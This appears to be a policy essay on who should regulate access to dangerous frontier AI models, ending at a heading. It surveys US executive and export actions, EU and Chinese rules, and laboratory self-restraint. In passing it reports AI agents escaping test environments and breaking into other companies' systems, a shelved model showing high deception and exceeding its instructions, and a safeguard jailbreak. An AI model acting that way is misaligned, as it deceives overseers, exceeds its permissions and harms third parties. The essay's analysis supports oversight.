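# An independent, democratically accountable regulator of access to dangerous AI models

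## What would a regulator of access to dangerous AI models decide?

A regulator of access to dangerous AI models would be a public body with legal power to decide who may use the most capable AI systems, and on what terms. The United States has no such body. In 2026 the companies that built the models made these decisions at first, and the executive branch then began to take over some of them, often informally. Proposals for a standing regulator concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and in particular those with a dangerous capability, an ability that could cause large-scale harm if misused. The two most often discussed are breaking into computer systems and helping to make biological weapons.

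### What makes a model dangerous

The clearest case so far is Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic did not train the model specifically to attack software, but it turned out to be very good at it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that it could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws that nobody had discovered before) in every major operating system and every major web browser. In one experiment, the Anthropic team tested how often Mythos Preview and an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, could turn flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

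Finding these flaws took little skill or money, which matters as much as how many were found. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the model in the evening for a way to take over a remote machine, and had a complete, working exploit by morning. A thousand runs against OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and found several dozen flaws, including a 27-year-old one that lets an attacker crash the machine remotely.

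The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. One was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say how the model would perform against a well-defended target. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system. About a month later, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version had completed the second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and the first in 6. A regulator's finding that a model lacks some ability may therefore soon be out of date.

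Regulating access is difficult because the skill that makes a model harmful also makes it useful. According to Carlini and colleagues, the improvements that made the model better at exploiting flaws also made it better at repairing them. They expect defenders to gain more in the long run, but attackers could be ahead during a dangerous period before then. If that is right, the danger depends heavily on who gets the model and when, which is the main reason to regulate access.

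### Four ways to make a model available

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Four are enough here.

Keeping a model inside the company is the most restrictive choice a developer can make, but it does not remove all risk. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests bypassed network restrictions between May and July 2026 and compromised parts of another company's systems. A rule that applies only at release would not have covered these agents.

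A developer can also offer the model only to approved users, or offer it to everyone through a service with safeguards. Anthropic took the first approach with Mythos Preview, which it released through Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June 2026 it took both approaches with a single underlying model. The public version, Claude Fable 5, came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect requests about topics like hacking or biology and pass them to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, offered to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, had some of those safeguards lifted. A regulator would therefore need to judge each combination of model, safeguards and users, not just the model.

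Finally, a developer can publish the weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines as the numerical parameters that determine a model's behaviour. Anyone can then download the model, run it and change it.

These options differ most in whether anyone can reverse the decision. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a company hosting a model can monitor how people use it, slow or cut off their access, fix the safeguards, or shut the model down. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shortly after their launch and later restored them. Suspending a model only partly reverses the decision to release it, because any exploit a user has already obtained still works.

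The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that once a model's weights are published, no one can roll back all existing copies. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large open model for less than $200 of computing, so a test of the original model is weak evidence about modified versions. However, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes that the largest open models take expertise to run and adapt, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers, and open weights let people audit a model independently, run it privately and rely less on a few suppliers. Still, a regulator can reverse a mistaken decision to permit a hosted service but not a mistaken decision to permit publication. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) accordingly treats publication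 of the weights as the critical boundary.

### Four decisions behind the word "access"

People who call for control of "access" often have different decisions in mind.

**Which models need control?** Legislators have mostly used computing power to decide, because it can be measured before training starts. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations; a US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. Computing power is a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to build capable models with less of it. Toh and Jain would keep it as a floor and add direct tests of dangerous capabilities. They sort systems into three tiers by capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and demonstrated safety. A system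 goes into the highest tier that any of these indicates, so a developer could not lower a powerful model's tier by labelling it educational.

**May a given model be released at all?** Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* proposes giving the regulator the power to pause a release. The regulator would test a model when its developer wants to make it broadly available, and could keep it off the market if the risk was unacceptable. It would have no power over training or internal testing. State laws in California and New York require developers to disclose what their models can do, but don't give regulators the power to halt a release.

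**Who may use a restricted model?** Anthropic, a private company, already makes such decisions through its *Cyber Verification Program*, which had three tiers as of October 2026. The first, for defensive work, is open to individuals and organisations that verify their identity and describe their work, with a decision normally due in two days. The second is for firms that test other people's defences by attacking them. They need further credentials, such as professional accreditation or staff with security certificates, and by default may give access to at most 75 people. The top tier, for offensive testing of systems like power grids and interbank transfers, allows 25 people, and the company reviews every application together with the US government. These are in effect licensing decisions, and they have commercial consequences. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*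 (2026) described the two companies as a new centre of power in the security industry, since they help choose which defenders get the strongest tools.

**When does permission end?** Under the same programme, Anthropic may narrow or withdraw a user's access at any time, in its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. Access can also end for every user of a model at once. When the US government used export controls in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's strongest models, the company could not quickly separate those users from the rest, so everyone lost access.

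The four decisions are also made on very different timescales. A regulator might revise its thresholds once a year and rule on a handful of releases, while applications from users arrive continually and serious misuse requires action within hours. It is not obvious that one institution should make all four decisions. Toh and Jain propose that an independent evaluation body define the tiers and govern access to them. The power to pause proposed in Just Security would cover only whether a model may go on general release, and would not change who chooses the approved users.

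### Testing and refusing

A regulator needs the power to refuse, whichever decisions it takes on. Most existing public bodies in the field lack that power. The AI Security Institute tests models and publishes results. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, works through voluntary agreements with developers. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argued that reviewing a model without consequence is not meaningful oversight. That criticism also applies to the plan the White House was then discussing, under which a review would not necessarily have blocked a release.

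More generally, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that companies build AI and decide whether to stop, while independent evaluators can only check it and warn. They define control as requiring identifiable people who can detect a problem, challenge the decision and stop it in time to make a difference.

Testing without a veto gives outsiders facts they would otherwise lack, and a developer may show more to a tester who cannot punish it. But the tester depends on the developer's goodwill at each step. Some developers accept that such testing is not enough. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) cites a June 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that someone should be able to block or reverse a release that falls short of safety standards.

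The US government showed in June 2026 that it could stop a model, but it had no law written for that purpose. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* (2026), Michael Froman described the use of export controls and similar tools as "ad hoc legal contortions" and warned that they leave companies exposed to the volatility of policymakers. Part of the case for a regulator is therefore that it would make refusals predictable, which raises the question of who could direct the officials making them.

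### Why independence and accountability pull apart

A regulator is formally independent when the law protects its members, budget and decisions from those who might want to direct them. It is democratically accountable when it must explain its decisions to elected institutions and the public, who can question, correct or replace the people who made them. These requirements can conflict, because anyone who can replace the regulator's members can also put pressure on them.

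Political scientists were studying this problem long before anyone proposed to regulate AI. *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (Majone, 1998) discusses "non-majoritarian institutions", public bodies such as central banks and competition authorities that do not answer directly to voters or their representatives. Majone argues that elected politicians delegate power to these bodies mainly to make long-term policy promises credible. No parliament can bind the next one, so people have little reason to trust politicians' promises about policy over many years. For example, a utility cannot move a plant once it is built, and politicians may then be tempted to force prices below cost. Investors foresee this and hold back. Delegating the decision to an agency one step removed from elections makes the promise believable. Delegation also saves politicians time and lets them avoid blame.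 Majone considers the usual explanation, that politicians delegate to get expertise, incomplete because legislators can hire experts and already write very detailed tax law.

Delegating to a regulator adds credibility only if the regulator is less prone to sudden reversals than politicians are and politicians cannot sway its decisions, so the government has to give up real influence. Gilardi (2007), in *Same, But Different*, noted that this is odd by the ordinary logic of delegation, which is to pick agents who share your goals.

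The argument applies to AI reasonably well. Developers spend heavily on a model before they know whether they may sell it, and a safety rule gives the public little protection if a government can waive it for a friendly company. The fit is imperfect, because AI policy also has to change when the facts change, which happens every few months. A regulator with strong protection against political pressure could also face too little pressure to act quickly.

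Majone observed that elected politicians can transfer their powers to an agency but not their legitimacy. Bovens and Schillemans (2020), in *Non-majoritarian Institutions and Representation*, add that citizens cannot vote an agency's officials out, so the agency has to justify itself by fair procedure and, above all, by good results, which are a weak basis in a crisis. That basis would probably be weaker still for a regulator of AI access, because its best results would be attacks that never happen, which nobody can count, while the companies and researchers who were refused a model would know what they had lost.

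In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Under this definition, a regulator that published every refusal of access would be transparent, but it would be accountable only if a specific body could question it about those refusals and it could face consequences. The forum need not impose the consequences itself, since an ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and leave parliament to act on it.

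Accountability in Bovens's sense comes after the fact, which is too late if the regulator wrongly allows a developer to publish the weights of a dangerous model. Parliament can dismiss the regulator's members, but that won't remove the copies already made. Much of the democratic control therefore has to come beforehand, through the criteria and procedures that the legislature writes.

Majone believed that good design could make independence and accountability support each other. He listed six things for the legislature to settle:

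- how much it delegates
- the form of the body and the method of appointment
- the procedures for decisions, including a duty to give reasons
- the procedure for overruling the body
- its money and terms of employment
- the monitoring that follows, by legislators, courts and others

He advised that overruling the agency should be "neither too easy nor too difficult". An agency that politicians can overrule without consequence is independent in name only, and one that they can hardly ever overrule loses legitimacy. He gave German merger control as a good example. A minister could override the Federal Cartel Office, but first had to obtain the opinion of a second independent body and had to act in full public view, so overrides were rare. His cautionary example was the European Central Bank, whose status could change, with minor exceptions, only by a treaty amendment that every member state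 accepted.

Even a well-written statute does not guarantee that a regulator will be independent in practice. Hanretty and Koop, in *Shall the law set them free?*, treat the step from formal to actual independence as one link in a long causal chain, which researchers have to test. An agency can also be independent in some respects but not others. It may decide cases freely and still depend on the government for its budget. Bovens and Schillemans report that when researchers surveyed the heads of autonomous agencies in seven Western countries, almost all of them still regarded central government as their most important stakeholder.

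### Independent of whom?

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, asks that regulators be free from undue influence by government, the regulated industry and other interested parties. A regulator of AI models could face such influence from at least three parties, and protecting it from one can expose it to another.

AI companies are the most familiar threat to a regulator's independence. They own most of the computing power and employ most of the people able to evaluate a frontier model. Hatheway pointed out that CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and that METR, a respected non-profit evaluator, accepts computing credits from the companies whose models it tests. These facts don't prove bias, but they show how hard it is to evaluate models without the industry's help. Such dependence can lead to capture, where a regulator serves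 the industry or the politicians in office instead of the public.

A president or government has interests of its own, since it buys AI systems for its armed forces and may be in dispute with the company whose model is under review. When the US government acted against Anthropic's models in 2026, the Pentagon had clashed with the company a few months earlier over limits on military use. Some observers saw the action as a continuation of that dispute, and Froman thought the true cause might never become public. A regulator with its own legal standing and a duty to give reasons would at least have had to state why it acted.

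The security agencies need separate treatment, although they are part of the government. In May 2026 the White House considered an option that would have had the National Security Agency and the director of national intelligence help oversee model reviews. Such agencies understand the threats better than almost anyone. But they also gather intelligence by breaking into foreign systems, so they have a use for the abilities they would be judging. Hatheway also objected that intelligence reviewers would neglect issues such as privacy. A regulator could hardly judge an application to test attacks on a power grid without the agencies' knowledge, but it could take their advice and let only its own members vote.

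## Who decides access now?

Between April and August 2026, the White House gained a large say over access without a new law from Congress. It used an executive order, letters from the Commerce Secretary, private requests and a review framework that the administration chose not to publish.

### The companies' own lists

When Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from the public in April, the company itself chose the partners of Project Glasswing. OpenAI did the same for its own cybersecurity model through a similar consortium, Daybreak. According to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), both companies often included major enterprise customers. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such partners were chosen for security or commercial reasons, since a bank that runs critical payment systems may also be a valuable customer. No statute specified whom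 either company should admit, and organisations they turned down had no public body to appeal to.

### A voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave a group of departments 60 days to set up a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for developers. The tests would include a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials. Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early.

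The 30 days come before the release to those partners rather than to the public, so the public may wait much longer than a month. The tests also cover only hacking, so a model that gave real help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at finding software flaws would fall outside the definition.

The order gives officials no power to compel. It rules out reading its section on frontier models as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so officials cannot cite the order to hold back a release. A closing clause adds that the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer or would-be partner cannot cite it to complain of delay or favouritism.

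The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, says the scheme could fall short if major developers decline to take part, officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review is too brief to find the risks. The order also provided no new money. The briefing also describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June that tells the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA is one of those agencies, so the official who decides which models count as dangerous also runs an agency that is likely to be a customer for them.

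### The letter of 12 June

On 12 June, ten days after the voluntary scheme began, the government imposed compulsory controls in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, to Anthropic. The company had put Fable 5 on general release only three days earlier, as the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) noted. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reproduces the letter's central sentence, which required Anthropic, until further notice, to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring the Mythos or Fable models to any foreign country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. That included foreigners on Anthropic's own staff in the United States, and the company switched both models off for everyone.

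The letter did not specify the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards in Fable 5. The company described the technique as asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It added that the US government had taken part in testing Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic was subject to the order and had reason to play the finding down, but the letter lacked the details outsiders would have needed to check the company's account.

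Other explanations circulated. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive had taken security concerns about the models to the Treasury Secretary. Besides the jailbreak and the quarrel with the Pentagon, Froman recorded a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of Mythos with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission. If that is right, the government already expected a say in which partners got access before any written rule gave it one.

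The legal basis was weak. Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A section of the export regulations also lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for that concern. But a rule about particular countries' intelligence services is an odd basis for excluding all foreigners, and the firm called this use of the rule unprecedented.

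It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, examines the question. Under the regulations, someone who "releases" controlled technology to a foreigner, even on American soil, has exported it. But a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer, and never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The department's own Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. According to Mayer Brown, the bureau had also issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and companies had relied on them since.

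Commerce could reply that access may leak the technology after all, because a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training on the answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unpersuasive because the regulations exclude object code (the machine-readable form of a program) from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada has sued, arguing among other things that the directive exceeded the department's powers.

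One department seems to have made the decision alone. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Some members of Congress had already asked for an explanation, but they could do so only after the models were gone. The *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, called the move a significant new application of export controls.

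The government undid the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for approved organisations, which he listed in an annex to his letter. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he said that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models, but he did not elaborate. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was due back worldwide the next day. The German broadcaster DW reported that Lutnick tied this decision to commitments by Anthropic, including one to detect and address security risks proactively. The episode took less than three weeks and ended in what looks like a negotiated settlement, in which Anthropic recovered its products and the government obtained promises about later ones.

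### GPT-5.6 and the first approved list

OpenAI restricted its model even though, as far as is known, it received no such letter. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick on 24 June. Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Less than two weeks earlier, his department had acted against Anthropic without review by other agencies, so there was evidently no settled procedure. A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

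On 26 June OpenAI launched the model to a small group only. The Next Web reported roughly 20 partners and called it the first time a US company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list. Accounts differ on the government's role. OpenAI wrote of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", while O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, described them as customers the administration had approved. The difference matters because a company can share a list with officials and still decide who is on it, but if officials can remove names, they are at least partly deciding who gets access.

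OpenAI complied but said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others. It presented the preview as the quickest way to a wide release. On 8 July, twelve days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had approved a wide release.

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, recounts this sequence in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that OpenAI's consent was voluntary in name only, because the company had just watched the government take Anthropic's models off the market. The timing fits, but Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models were taken offline, so fear of the same treatment cannot be the whole explanation.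 A company might also cooperate because it takes the risk seriously, or because it wants a good relationship with a large customer.

### Gold Eagle

In mid-July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order had called for. The order asks the clearinghouse only to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm them and help distribute the repairs. But on 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which companies and other bodies could have the latest frontier models. Quartz (2026), drawing on the same report, described Gold Eagle as a central government body with authority to decide which partners get access. On that account, the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak now need the government's approval (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

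The White House disputes this. An official told CNBC that the White House does not provide approvals for AI releases by private companies, and the administration calls participation voluntary.

Neither account has a named source or a document behind it, so an outsider cannot tell which is right. The June order lends some support to each. It gives the government a part in choosing trusted partners, but as a collaborator with developers that have opted in, and it assigns that task to the review framework, not the clearinghouse. The GPT-5.6 launch shows how collaboration might work in practice. If a company submits its list, waits for an answer and drops the names that officials dislike, it has in effect asked for approval, whether or not any rule required it to. If a company kept a partner the government objected to, the consequences would show whether approval is required.

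### The framework nobody outside may read

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. On 4 August White House staff briefed a small number of companies on the finished framework, and the administration said it did not plan to publish it. The public knows about its contents only from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. A developer may submit such a model for up to 30 days, during which it would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. The company's own employees would have only limited access. Various administration officials, rather than a single office, would review the model.

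The limit on employees is the most interesting of these terms because it would cover a company's internal use of an unreleased model, at least for a month, if the company agreed to it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, observed that many earlier proposals did not address such use.

Conner returned to the framework in October, in the online publication Lawfare. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to its text, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

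On coverage, Axios' sources said the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The tests that might clarify these terms are classified. There are good reasons to keep the details of a hacking test secret, since attackers could learn from them what to look for and developers could train their models to pass. But the government could still disclose who has to take the test. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed benchmarks secret while publishing a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, that developers could use to check whether they face review.

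Open models appear to be outside the framework, even though theirs is the only kind of release that nobody can reverse. According to Axios, the text says that nothing in it restricts open models once they are released. Their exclusion may not help the firms that publish weights either. Nolan found that some companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model, and some feared that customers would switch to closed products that looked "government-approved".

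Who may read the text also affects competition. Nolan's source said only a handful of companies were in the room. Their smaller competitors cannot prepare for standards they have not seen, and neither can firms that hope to become trusted partners. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America and reported confusion over the programme. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that month that the text was still unpublished.

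Conner's point about foreign governments matters for safety as well as diplomacy. Britain's AI Security Institute was among the bodies that tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. If the framework kept new models from foreign governments during the review, or left those governments off the list of trusted partners, the institute would have to wait for access, and it is one of the few public sources of independent evidence. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government qualifies as a trusted partner.

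In the earlier article for the Center for American Progress, Conner describes what secrecy would make possible. An administration could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. It could also delay one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Conner presents both examples as hypotheticals, without evidence that either has happened. Conner also acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. But under the present arrangement, the public would have trouble telling a legitimate intervention from a corrupt one.

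That worry crosses party lines. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the June order as a licensing and pre-approval regime that was involuntary in fact, if not in name. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made much the same point to Nolan and predicted something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's rules. Rep. Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring a bill on the subject, wants a civilian agency to do the work. These critics disagree about how much regulation AI needs, but they all object to rules that only the regulator and a few of those it regulates can read.

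At the end of September, Trump and AI executives signed a voluntary accord. Such an accord may improve cooperation, but like the June order, it does not bind a later president, give a rejected partner a way to appeal, or give the NSA's designations a basis in statute. The framework was still unpublished when Conner's Lawfare article appeared on 13 October.

### Who decides elsewhere

The European Union does not license general-purpose AI models before release, although one AI executive, speaking anonymously to Politico, called the American arrangement "a de facto European-style licensing regime", as The Next Web reported. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the Act's computing threshold, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate smaller models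 as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as the number of users and benchmark performance, which are listed in an annex to the Act.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model's availability or order its withdrawal. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a developer can challenge a decision in the EU's courts. Europe therefore has much of what Washington's arrangement lacks, but it does not have an independent regulator, because the AI Office, which carries out this work, is part of the Commission, the EU's executive.

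The Commission's powers are also untested in a hard case. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month, after AI agents from both companies had escaped test environments and broken into other systems. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so the companies may argue that the Commission has no jurisdiction.

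China requires approval before release, but for a different purpose. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, registration is permission to launch. A public national standard lists the risks to test for, but many of them concern political and other unlawful content, and hacking ability is not the focus. The Measures set out no appeal procedure of their own. China's example shows that a state can review models before launch on a large scale, but it is much less useful for learning how to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. The regulator also answers to the ruling party, so it is not independent.

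In the American states with frontier AI laws, the developer still decides who gets access to its models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, from 2028. These laws produce information that a regulator of access would need.

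| Where | Who decides | Legal basis | Published criteria | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, voluntary review | NSA director designates models; various officials review them | Executive Order 14409 | None: tests classified, framework unpublished | None in the order |
| US, export controls | Commerce Secretary | Export Control Reform Act and regulations | None specific to AI models | A customer's lawsuit, filed in June 2026 |
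| European Union | European Commission, after release | AI Act | Computing threshold and listed criteria | EU courts |
| China | Cyberspace Administration, before release | Interim Measures of 2023 | National standard, largely on content | No special procedure |
| California, New York, Illinois | The developer | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Thresholds for who must disclose and report | No official decision on release to appeal |

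## Why not leave the decision to each laboratory?

California, New York and Illinois leave the release decision with the developer, and there is a serious case for doing so everywhere. The company that trained a model knows it best, can test it before anyone else sees it, and can withdraw it within hours without a hearing. In autumn 2026, two leading laboratories also showed they were willing to hold models back.

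### The companies' record

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was due to launch in October and promised a major improvement at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that it had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI made the decision without needing an outsider to find or prove the fault.

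Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

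These decisions carried a commercial risk, but OpenAI also had business reasons to shelve a model that deceives customers and oversteps its instructions, because customers dislike that behaviour. A harder test of a company's judgement is whether it will hold back a model that serves paying customers well but endangers people who will never use it. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview in April comes closer to that case.

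One company's restraint may also achieve little if its rivals carry on. Lotz reported that Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because the leading US companies are seldom more than a few months apart. But if they are that close, a rival could soon build what Anthropic had delayed.

Companies also do not always understand what they have built. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in 2026, engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three similar incidents, and later a fourth. Anthropic could investigate quickly, but it did so only after a competitor's disclosure gave it a reason to look.

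In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes a broader argument for trusting careful companies. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practice spreads to its rivals. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says that those companies then nearly always take more interest in it. He admits that a race to the bottom is also "very real", and that a leading company speeds everyone up. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers Anthropic's standards still woefully inadequate, so he thinks copying them does little to make up for a faster race.

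### Who gains, who pays and who goes first

A company that releases a model keeps the revenue, while other people bear most of the harm. Suppose a release would earn $1 billion and carries a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, which exceeds the revenue, so the release is a net loss for society. But if the courts would make the company pay only a tenth of the damage, its expected cost is $200 million, and it would still expect to profit from the release.

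The figures are invented, and the same reasoning can also imply that a company will release too little. When a defender uses a model to repair widely used software, everyone who runs that software benefits, but the model's developer earns nothing from most of them. The argument therefore shows that a company's interests differ from the public's, but not whether the company will release too much or too little.

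Stricter liability would narrow the gap. Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but neither he nor Mowshowitz thinks liability is enough on its own. A lawsuit comes after the damage, and a victim may struggle to show which model an attacker used.

Competition discourages laboratories from being cautious. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Two companies might both prefer that both slow down, yet each does better by hurrying, whatever the other does. Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one laboratory would mainly change who leads the field, according to Quartz (2026). The company added that training runs are easy to conceal, so any joint pause would need a way for companies to check on each other.

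Caution does not necessarily hurt a laboratory commercially, however. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its November pause. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Fortune's (2026) observation that the two leading companies had begun competing to look more attentive to safety. They still had to avoid slowing so much that customers left for a more capable product.

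Many people who work at the laboratories do not want this decision left to the laboratories. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development if necessary. Amodei has proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared safety standards, but it also defends competition as a way to prevent a concentration of power. That concern also applies to a regulator, because a single body that controls access would hold a great deal of power.

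Finally, a company that restricts a model decides who can defend themselves first. If the maker of an operating system uses the model to find and repair flaws, all its customers benefit from the update. But a hospital or foreign ministry with its own software remains exposed until it gets access. The restriction also protects people only if the company can enforce it, and Just Security noted reports that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos within weeks of its announcement.

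### Five careful laboratories

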